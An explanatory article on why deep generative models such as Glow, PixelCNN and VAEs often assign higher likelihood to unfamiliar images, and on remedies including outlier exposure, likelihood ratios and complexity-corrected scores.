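# Hierarchical variational autoencoders and whether deep generative models recognise unfamiliar inputs

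## What density models are and what was expected of them before 2018

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution behind a collection of data, such as photographs of faces, and can produce new examples from it. Many of these models also assign a probability density to any input. That density ought to be high for inputs like the training data and low for all others, which makes it a natural tool for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution from the training data. In 2018 several groups found that deep generative models often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. One solution proposed in 2021 uses hierarchical variational autoencoders, which describe an image through several layers of hidden variables.

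### Confident errors and Bishop's proposal

People want such a detector largely because of how classifiers fail. A network that sorts inputs into K classes usually ends in a softmax function, which turns the raw outputs a₁, …, a_K into class probabilities exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observed that classifiers tend to fail when training and test distributions differ, and that they often make high-confidence predictions when they do. They attributed this partly to the exponential, which grows very fast. With two classes and raw outputs of 2 and 0, the favoured class gets a probability of 0.88; raising the 2 to 5 increases it to 0.993. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, cite a 2017 case in which rotating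 a handwritten digit led a network to predict another class with high confidence.

Refusing to act on low-confidence predictions does not solve this. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, set out the usual rule: accept the classification if the largest class probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise pass the case to a human expert. This catches inputs that lie where two classes overlap. It can miss inputs that lie far from every class, and Bayes' theorem shows why:

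P(C_k|x) = p(x|C_k) P(C_k) / p(x)

Calculating the probability of a class given an input x involves dividing by p(x), the overall density of inputs, which removes information about how rare x is. Take two equally common classes whose inputs follow bell curves of variance 1, centred on +1 and −1. At x = 10, the probability of the class centred on +1 is about 0.999999998, even though p(x) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes rejecting inputs because they are ambiguous from rejecting them because they are novel, and describes density models as well suited to the latter.

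Christopher Bishop had made that proposal in 1994. His paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified novel inputs as an important source of error once a network is in routine use, and demonstrated a quantitative test for novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. A density is fitted to the training inputs, and the network's answer to a new input is treated as unreliable if the input's density falls below a threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues reason that the classifier probably had too few examples in that region to make a reliable decision. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes a common way to choose the threshold, so that the region above it holds a set share of the probability mass. If that share is 95%, about one familiar input in twenty will raise a false alarm. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*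 (2020) expresses the same idea as an anomaly score, s(x) = −log p(x), which is high where the density is low. Taking the logarithm leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.

*Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* used kernel density estimates and mixture models to reject unknown fault types in a NASA application, on the ground that a learned model "must know the boundaries of its own experience". It appeared two years before the work by Bishop that *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) credits as the first to suggest generative models for out-of-distribution detection. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) paired a density model of the inputs with a classifier, and *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to normal medical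 recordings to detect epileptic seizures. The approach was still in use in 2019, when *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* trained a classifier and density estimators jointly to guarantee low confidence far from the training data.

### Two senses of not knowing

Bishop's recipe treats an input's low density as evidence that the network is unreliable on that input. The phrase "knowing what it does not know" can refer to either the low density or the unreliability. An input has low likelihood when a fitted model assigns it low density. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data would reduce it.

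In *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*, Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) examined how closely error bars follow the density of the training inputs in regression, where a network predicts a number and attaches an error bar to it. The variance behind the error bar is the sum of the noise in the data and the uncertainty about the network's weights. In their simplest model, the input space is divided into separate bins, and the prediction in each bin is effectively the average of the n noisy training targets there. The weight uncertainty is then roughly the noise variance divided by n, so it shrinks as the bin fills up. For smoother models, they derived an approximate version of this law, in which the variance is inversely proportional to N p(x) V(x), where N is the number of training points, p(x) the input density and V(x) a volume around x. Bishop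 had conjectured such a relationship in 1994. When they trained models on 1,000 points from a mixture of two Gaussians, the inverse of the variance followed the density closely.

However, the law holds at best where data are dense, and there the noise is much larger than the weight uncertainty anyway. It fails in sparse regions, which are the ones that matter for OOD detection. A single isolated training point reduces the error bar to less than twice the noise variance, although the density around it is very low. The uncertainty stays at its prior value at any point that the prior treats as unrelated to all the training data, whereas a density can keep falling with distance. The two quantities can therefore rank unfamiliar inputs differently. More data also reduces epistemic uncertainty without making a rare input any less rare.

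Most of the argument over deep generative models concerns likelihood. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) describe the expectation that a model of the training distribution should give low likelihood to out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because these come from regions where the learned density has little or no support.

### Fitting a density

A density model is a function p(x; θ) with adjustable parameters θ, in modern work the weights of a neural network. Training looks for the θ that brings it closest to the true distribution p_data, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

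KL(p_data ‖ p) = −E[log p(x; θ)] − H(p_data)

The expectation E is taken over the true data, and H is the entropy of the true distribution, which training cannot change. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average log density of the training examples, which is called maximum likelihood. This rewards high density at the training points and lowers density elsewhere only because the total must integrate to one.

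The density p(x) that a trained model assigns to an input is called its likelihood, although only the integral of a density over a region is a probability. A density can exceed 1. For example, a uniform distribution over an interval 0.1 wide has density 10 everywhere in that interval. Density also depends on units. Measuring pixel brightness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 256 multiplies the density of the same image, if it has 3,072 values, by 256 to the power 3,072. Adding a little random noise to the images during training imitates integration over a small region and brings the output nearer to a probability. Nalisnick and colleagues did this for all their models.

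Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Here D is the number of input values, and a lower score means the input is more likely under the model. On the usual brightness scale, a model that spreads its density evenly over all 256 levels of every value scores 8. A small model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on colour photographs scored 3.46 on held-out photographs of the same kind. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per value adds up to 307 bits over 3,072 values, which is a factor of about 10⁹² in density.

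### Three families of model

An autoregressive model puts the input values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. By the chain rule of probability, the density of the whole input is the product p(x₁) p(x₂|x₁) ⋯ p(x_D|x₁, …, x_{D−1}), so the log-likelihood is a sum of D terms. PixelCNN (van den Oord et al., 2016) applies this to images with a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. It orders the pixels row by row and masks the filters so that each prediction depends only on pixels above and to the left. It can compute an image's exact likelihood quickly, but generating an image is slow because the values have to be produced one after another.

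A normalizing flow maps each image x through an invertible function f to a vector z = f(x) of the same size, for which the designer has chosen a simple density p_z in advance, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. With one variable and f(x) = 2x, f maps an interval of width 1 to one of width 2, so the density at x is twice p_z(2x). Most flows use coupling layers to make the determinant easy to compute. A coupling layer splits its input into halves A and B and feeds B into two neural networks, which output a log-scale s and a shift t. It multiplies A by exp(s), adds t, and copies B unchanged. Because the output contains B, one can recompute s and t and reverse the step. The log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s. Glow,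 which Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, stacks many such layers and mixes the colour channels and features between layers.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Kingma and Welling and by Rezende and colleagues, generates each image from a latent variable z, which is an unobserved vector. The basic VAE has one latent layer. The prior p(z) is commonly a standard Gaussian, and a decoder network turns z into a distribution p(x|z) over images. The likelihood of an image x is the integral of p(x|z) p(z) over all values of z, which is generally intractable. A second network, the encoder, therefore supplies an approximate posterior q(z|x), a distribution over the values of z that could plausibly have produced x.

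The encoder makes a computable bound possible. For any z, p(x) equals p(x, z) / p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the true posterior, which nobody can compute. Taking logarithms, averaging over z from the encoder's distribution, and multiplying and dividing by q(z|x) gives

log p(x) = E_q[log (p(x, z) / q(z|x))] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the expectation on its own is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which training raises. Since p(x, z) = p(x|z) p(z), it splits into two terms:

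ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, E_q[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder can restore the image from its code. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the code's distribution moves away from the prior. When the ELBO is used for detection, a low value may mean that the image has low likelihood, or only that the encoder approximates the posterior badly for that image. PixelCNN and Glow do not have this ambiguity. Havtorn and colleagues note that a single latent variable also limits how well a VAE can fit natural images. Stacking several latent layers is one way to improve the fit.

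### Image sets and measures of detection

The standard test is to train a model on one image set, then compare its scores on held-out images from that set with its scores on same-sized images from another set. Five image sets appear often in these tests.

| Image set | What it shows | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, greyscale (784 values) |
| FashionMNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 28 × 28, greyscale (784 values) |
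| CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of animal and vehicle, such as dogs, horses and trucks | 32 × 32, colour (3,072 values) |
| SVHN | house numbers in street photographs | 32 × 32, colour (3,072 values) |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | colour; researchers shrink the images, often to 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 |

To see how the measures of success work, suppose that a detector gives five unfamiliar images the scores 10, 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five familiar ones the scores 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, where higher means stranger. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. FPR80 is the share of familiar images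 wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 80% of the unfamiliar ones. Here a threshold of 6 catches four of the five unfamiliar images and also flags the familiar image with score 8, so FPR80 is 0.2.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on precision, the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar. As the threshold moves down the list, precision at each successive unfamiliar image is 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8. The usual estimate of the area is the average of these values, about 0.84. Unlike the other two measures, AUPRC changes with the mix of images. With ten familiar images instead of one at each of the five familiar scores, it drops to 0.53, while AUROC and FPR80 do not change. A detector in use would also need a fixed threshold, which its operator would have to choose without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

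Before 2018, researchers seemed to have little reason to doubt that density models would do well on such tests. Bishop's idea came up again in a panel discussion at a 2017 meeting on approximate Bayesian inference. Nalisnick and colleagues began their experiments expecting a well-calibrated model to assign higher density to its training data than to another data set.

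## The 2018 finding that unfamiliar images can receive higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, then compared its scores on held-out test images with its scores on same-sized images from SVHN and MNIST. Their version was small enough to fit on one graphics processor, but it scored close to the full-sized original's 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

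| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images | 2.389 (SVHN) | 1.833 (MNIST) |
| A constant image | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 0.339 (black) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

A flow trained on animals and vehicles gives house numbers a higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap is 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of an image, which makes the density higher by a factor of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴. A flow trained on clothes likewise gives digits a higher likelihood than new pictures of clothes, with a gap of 1.125 bits per value, or 882 bits over the 784 values of an image.

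Overfitting cannot explain the higher likelihood of the SVHN images, because the CIFAR-10 flow's scores on training and test images differ by only 0.078 bits. A few extreme images are not distorting the averages either, since the histograms show the SVHN scores as a whole shifted towards higher likelihood. Random noise did receive a low likelihood, scoring almost twice the 8 bits of a model that spreads its density evenly. The constant images had the highest likelihood of all, so a detector with a likelihood threshold would reject the noise but accept a blank grey image.

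Training on an image set still improves its score. A Glow trained on SVHN scored 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, against 2.389 for the one trained on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 flow needs about 1,020 more bits to encode each house number. But house numbers score better than animals and vehicles under either flow, and this difference hides the increase. A detector cannot measure the increase directly because it has no model of the unfamiliar images.

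The effect also appeared with other image sets and models. Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to faces. When trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, Glow gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred different classes. PixelCNN, a VAE and an earlier type of flow showed the same effect.

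Swapping the image sets removed the effect. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST. Likelihood can therefore seem to detect unfamiliar images very well or not at all, depending on which of the two sets the model was trained on. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) also reports a distribution mismatch in SVHN that makes it a problematic benchmark.

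Nalisnick and colleagues also checked whether the result came from an unlucky training run. They trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap barely changed. SVHN also received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

### Separating the two parts of a flow's likelihood

To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues focused on flows and examined the two terms of their exact log-likelihood separately: the latent term, log p_z(f(x)), and the volume term, log |det ∂f/∂x|. In Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the latent term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was clearly higher, enough to give SVHN the higher total.

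The volume term was already suspect because maximum likelihood rewards a large determinant, and therefore a mapping that reacts strongly to small changes in its input. Many older training methods instead penalise large derivatives, because small changes in an input are often noise. The potential influence of the volume term also grows with image size. If f never stretches a distance by more than a factor of L, the term is at most D log L, where D is the number of input values.

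One variant of Glow limits this influence by computing its scaling factors with a sigmoid, as the original Glow code does, instead of an exponential. A sigmoid always stays below 1, so the coupling layers can only shrink volume, but this did not fix the problem.

A more decisive experiment used a constant-volume Glow, which adds the shift t to half of the values in each coupling layer but does not multiply them by exp(s). The only remaining stretching comes from the steps that mix the channels, which apply the same matrix of learned weights at every position. The matrix's determinant does not depend on the image, so the volume term is the same for every image and cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still received a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images, so the effect can occur without differences in the volume term, although the term contributes to it in ordinary Glow.

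### Why lower variance can mean higher likelihood

Constant-volume flows are simple enough to analyse approximately, and a one-dimensional example shows the idea. Suppose that a model has learned a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 from data with that same distribution. Its average log density, in natural logarithms, on any data with mean 0 and variance v is −0.919 − v/2. The training data score −1.419. Unfamiliar data with variance 0.25 score higher, at −1.044, and an input that always equals 0 gets the highest possible score, −0.919. The effect disappears if the Gaussian is instead fitted to the data with variance 0.25, because those data then score −0.726 and the data with variance 1 score −2.226.

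Nalisnick and colleagues applied the same idea to images by approximating the log-likelihood near a point x₀ with a second-order expansion:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g holds the first derivatives of log p at x₀ and H the second derivatives, which describe its curvature. The next step is to average this expression over the unfamiliar distribution q, average it over the training distribution p_data, and subtract the second average from the first. The constant cancels. If both distributions have mean x₀, the linear term averages to zero. What remains is

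E_q[log p(x)] − E_data[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_data)]

where Σ_q and Σ_data are the covariance matrices of the two distributions and the trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If the covariance matrices are themselves diagonal, which means that pixel values do not vary together, the right-hand side has a simple reading. For each pixel value, multiply the curvature by the difference in variance, then add up the results and halve the total. Near a peak the log density curves downwards, so the curvature is negative and the distribution with less variance gets the higher average.

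In a constant-volume flow, the volume term has no curvature. The latent term is −‖f(x)‖²/2σ² plus a constant, where σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues treat f as having a fixed slope α_c for each colour channel c, which they calculate from the channel-mixing weights. The curvature is then −α_c²/σ². Inserting the measured variances of SVHN and CIFAR-10, summed over the 32 × 32 positions in each channel, gives

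E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR[log p(x)]
≈ −(1/2σ²) [α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1)]
= (1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²]

A square cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the flow has learned. This agrees with the findings that the gap persisted during training and that averaging over five Glow models did not remove it. The sign of the predicted gap also stays the same for any log-concave latent density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards, such as a Laplace or logistic distribution. The weights control the size of the gap. With σ and all three slopes equal to 1, the formula gives only about 24 bits per image.

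Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have roughly the same mean, but SVHN images vary less around it, so they lie nearer the centre, where the density is higher. The phrase refers only to pixel statistics, since CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers. The same reasoning explains why the flow trained on ImageNet assigns higher likelihoods to sets with lower variance. Of the sets they compared, ImageNet has the highest variance and SVHN the lowest, with the two CIFAR sets in between.

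They also tested the explanation by changing the images' variance. Moving every pixel value towards 128, the middle of the brightness range, makes an image greyer and reduces its variance. This increased the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) found a similar pattern in another kind of model trained on CIFAR-10. Images with dull backgrounds tended to get a higher likelihood than those with strong contrast, because the model can easily reconstruct pixel values close to the mean image.

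### Limits of the variance explanation

The graying test shows that variance affects likelihood, but not that it explains the whole gap. Nalisnick and colleagues call their approximation crude. A second-order expansion is accurate only near x₀, here the mean image, and real photographs can lie far from it. The assumption of equal means is also only roughly true. SVHN's means fall within the range of CIFAR-10's, but at individual positions the two differ by up to 38 brightness levels out of 256. Assuming diagonal covariances ignores the strong similarity between neighbouring pixels in natural images.

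Another simplification affects the claim that the result holds for any weights. The derivation takes the slope of the shifting steps to be one. This is correct for the values that a layer shifts, but a neural network computes the shift from the other half of the values, and the derivation ignores that dependence. Without it, the flow is a linear map and its density is Gaussian. The closed formula is therefore exact only for a much simpler model than the one trained in the paper. It does not cover ordinary Glow, because the volume term there also has curvature, and it does not apply to PixelCNN or VAEs.

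*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) tested the variance explanation using a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 that gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Adding slight noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Independent noise of less than two brightness levels out of 256 would produce such an increase. If variance determined the ranking, this noise should not have changed it, but the ranking reversed completely. This is strong evidence against an explanation based on per-pixel variance alone. Correlations between pixels could still be part of the explanation, because even faint noise makes smooth areas less smooth.

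The choice of latent distribution can also affect how strongly models favour unfamiliar images. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) replaced the standard Gaussian in VAEs and Glow with a mixture of two Gaussians, and trained the models on two classes of FashionMNIST. The mixture reduced the effect. This does not contradict the formula, because a mixture with two separate peaks is not log-concave. The experiments used small subsets of the data because full image sets would have needed many clusters.

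A more direct explanation for autoregressive models is how easily they predict each pixel. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) examined PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN. The model gives a pixel a high likelihood when its best guess is close to the true value and its uncertainty is low. When trained on CIFAR-10, it predicted SVHN pixels with less error than CIFAR-10 pixels. Nalisnick and colleagues had drawn a similar but broader conclusion, that the models seem to capture low-level statistics rather than what an image depicts. They left open whether this is a fault in the models or a fundamental limit of likelihood in high dimensions.

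### Other reports from the same period

Three other groups found similar failures at about the same time. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) measured an AUROC of 0.075 for a single Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, far worse than guessing. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.925, but it would lower the AUROC from 0.938 to 0.062 against shrunken ImageNet images and from 1.0 to 0 against random noise.

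They also trained VAEs and found the same asymmetry. One trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.423 against MNIST, while one trained on MNIST separated the two datasets perfectly. The FashionMNIST model's decoder reproduced clothes properly but turned digits into barely recognisable shapes, yet the pixel-level reconstruction errors, which made up most of the likelihood estimate, were similar for both. Choi and colleagues proposed penalising inputs on which independently trained models disagree, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) did not find that flow-matching models, a newer kind of flow, consistently disagreed more on SVHN.

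Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, first released in 2018, tested PixelCNN++ alongside many other detectors. Each test combined a set of familiar images, a set of outliers for setting the threshold, and another set of outliers for testing. Averaged over 308 combinations, thresholding the likelihood had a "surprisingly low accuracy", and in some settings it did worse than guessing. Thresholding the reconstruction error of a simple autoencoder, which compresses an image and then restores it, did better on every familiar set. Shafaei and colleagues suspected that the network estimates likelihood well only near its training data. This could explain why the scores are unreliable, but not why SVHN images systematically receive likelihoods that are too high.

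The problem persists in newer models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that even a Diffusion Transformer, a much later kind of image generator than the 2018 models, can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the problem the "likelihood paradox".

### Outlier exposure

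The third group not only reported the problem but also proposed a remedy. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.158 against SVHN. Their method, outlier exposure, shows the model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training and teaches it to score them differently. It minimises

average familiar loss + λ × average outlier loss

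where λ sets the weight of the outliers. The outlier loss depends on the model. For a classifier, it rewards equal probabilities for all classes when the input is an outlier. For PixelCNN++, it compares a familiar image x_in with an outlier x_out:

max{0, number of pixels + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)}

Here nll is the negative log-likelihood. The loss falls to zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel. Until then, training lowers the outlier's likelihood relative to the familiar image's.

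Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection of small web images, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR sets. No training outliers came from the test sets. They first trained PixelCNN++ normally, then fine-tuned it for two passes with the new loss. The table includes FPR95, which is like FPR80 but uses a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images.

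| Unfamiliar images | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 98.8% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | 96.8% | 48.9% |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 | 86.1% | 50.3% |
| Average of all eight test sets | 0.658 | 0.837 | 66.6% | 46.4% |

The improvement on SVHN is large, and it carries over from general web pictures to house numbers the model never saw. But the model is still a poor detector, because it wrongly flags 87% of the familiar images when set to catch 95% of the house numbers. The same treatment also improved classifiers, which ended up much stronger, with their average AUROC for CIFAR-10 rising from 0.893 to 0.978.

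Success depends heavily on the choice of outliers. Familiar images with added noise did not work, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and did no better on new kinds of outlier. Images from a generative network helped less than real ones. Variety mattered more than quantity, and a random sample of 50,000 tiny images worked nearly as well as a much larger one. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUPRC of 0.785 with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 0.851 with thirty, but classes beyond fifty added almost nothing. Using CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped.

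After fine-tuning with outlier exposure, PixelCNN++ still computes a valid density, but the extra loss pulls that density away from the best fit to the training data. Its likelihood score now reflects how CIFAR-10 differs from a chosen collection of other images, whereas Bishop's proposal needed only familiar data.

Choi and colleagues object to training a classifier on anomalies because someone has to specify the anomalies in advance. They consider this a severe flaw when anomalies are rare, as with medical seizures, or when an adversary designs them. Outlier exposure weakens the requirement, since its outliers need not match later ones, but it still assumes that what the model learns from them will carry over. Shafaei and colleagues found that a classifier trained directly to separate familiar images from one set of outliers was almost perfect on those two sets, but its average accuracy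 fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found the same weakness in detection scores fitted on example outliers. Part of their reported gain came from recognising particular image collections, and that part disappeared when the entire test collection was excluded from the fitting.

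## Correcting the likelihood for background and image complexity, from 2019

Outlier exposure needs a collection of unfamiliar images to train on. In 2019 two groups tried to correct the likelihood score instead. They suspected that much of an image's likelihood comes from content that most images share, such as plain backgrounds and smooth surfaces, so each used a second, more general model to estimate that part and subtracted it.

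### A second model for the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide each input into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which carries the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and a detector should use only the second factor. In practice it is hard to say which pixels belong to which part. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model, with density p₀, on corrupted copies of the training data and score each input by the log-ratio

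LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

The corruption replaces each value, with probability μ, by a different value chosen at random. With a suitable μ, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, this destroys the shapes but keeps the overall statistics. An optional penalty on large weights also keeps the second model from memorising detail. If both models fit the background equally well, the background terms cancel, leaving roughly log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S). A low ratio marks the input as unfamiliar.

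As an invented example, suppose that each black background pixel lowers an image's log-likelihood by 0.1 bits under both models. A digit has 634 background pixels and 150 stroke pixels, and each stroke pixel lowers the log-likelihood by 4 bits under both models, so the total is about −663 bits. A shirt covers 400 pixels, each of which lowers the log-likelihood by 4 bits under the first model and 5 under the second, so its total under the first model is about −1,638 bits. The first model gives the digit a much higher likelihood, but the log-likelihood ratio is 0 for the digit and +400 bits for the shirt.

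Ren and colleagues developed the method for identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. By one estimate, 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to unknown bacteria, so a classifier would often receive sequences from unfamiliar classes. Their test splits the classes by date of discovery. Ten discovered before 2011 are treated as familiar, 60 from 2011 to 2016 are used for tuning, and 60 from after 2016 are used for the final test. Each input is a sequence of 250 letters. The density model is an LSTM, a network that reads the sequence in order and predicts each letter from those before it. The likelihood it assigned depended heavily on the share of G and C in the sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria.

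The image experiments used PixelCNN++. Under the model trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, which supports the background hypothesis.

| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | FPR80, likelihood | FPR80, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.066 |
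| Known and newly found bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 | 0.661 | 0.474 |

The ratio beat every other method that Ren and colleagues tried on the DNA test, where the next best had an AUROC of 0.697. But if it were set to catch 80% of the new bacteria, it would still wrongly flag 47% of the familiar sequences. New classes that were genetically close to familiar ones tended to be harder to detect. The CIFAR-10 result is also less reliable than it looks from the average alone. The reported error on its FPR80 is 0.123, almost twice the average, so some training runs must have done much worse than others.

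How well the ratio works also depends on the kind of model. Xiao and colleagues later reported that it had an AUROC of only 0.265 with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN.

Another objection is that Ren and colleagues chose μ and the weight penalty by checking how well the ratio detected known outliers. These outliers were never the ones used in the final test. For CIFAR-10, however, they were greyed versions of its own images, and Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that greying raises the likelihood. The tuning therefore favoured a background model that corrects the same error that SVHN causes. Ren and colleagues also report that simulated outliers can replace real ones, but simulating them still requires some idea of what an outlier looks like.

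### Subtracting the size of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary file compressor as the general model. They had noticed that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives simple images high likelihoods regardless of their content. To test this, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, until a single block filled the whole image with one colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although none of these images resembled a photograph.

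For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, an image's likelihood had a correlation of −0.94 with the size of its PNG file. Scoring images by file size alone, with larger files counted as stranger, gave an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. Both scores usually rated SVHN images as less strange than CIFAR-10 images, even though PNG compression involves no training on CIFAR-10.

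Their score subtracts the compressed size from the cost under the model:

S(x) = [−log₂ p(x) − L(x)] / D

Here L(x) is the length of the compressed file in bits, D is the number of input values, and a high S marks an unfamiliar image. Take a house number that costs the flow 2.4 bits per value, close to the average in 2018, and suppose that it compresses to 768 bytes. That is 6,144 bits, or 2.0 per value, so S is +0.4. A photograph of a dog that costs the flow 3.5 bits per value and compresses to 1,536 bytes, or 4.0 bits per value, has an S of −0.5. The flow finds the house number more likely, but it does worse than the compressor on the house number and better on the dog. (The file sizes are invented.)

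The score is a likelihood ratio because a code of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). If the trained model and the compressor are equally plausible beforehand, a positive S favours the compressor. No further training is needed, but the choice of compressor matters a great deal. Serrà and colleagues tried three lossless formats, which restore the image exactly, and obtained these AUROCs with Glow:

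| Familiar and unfamiliar images | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| FashionMNIST and MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

Using a compressor assumes that the images it compresses well are also the ones to which the flow gives high likelihood, apart from the effect of what the flow has learned about its own training set. The ideal measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the image, but this cannot be computed, and any real compressor gives only an upper bound on it. Serrà and colleagues suggest taking the smallest file that several compressors produce. In their tests FLIF nearly always produced the smallest file, yet using JPEG2000 gave better detection on SVHN and failed completely on MNIST. Smaller files therefore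 do not guarantee better detection, and an operator who does not know what the outliers will be cannot tell which compressor to trust.

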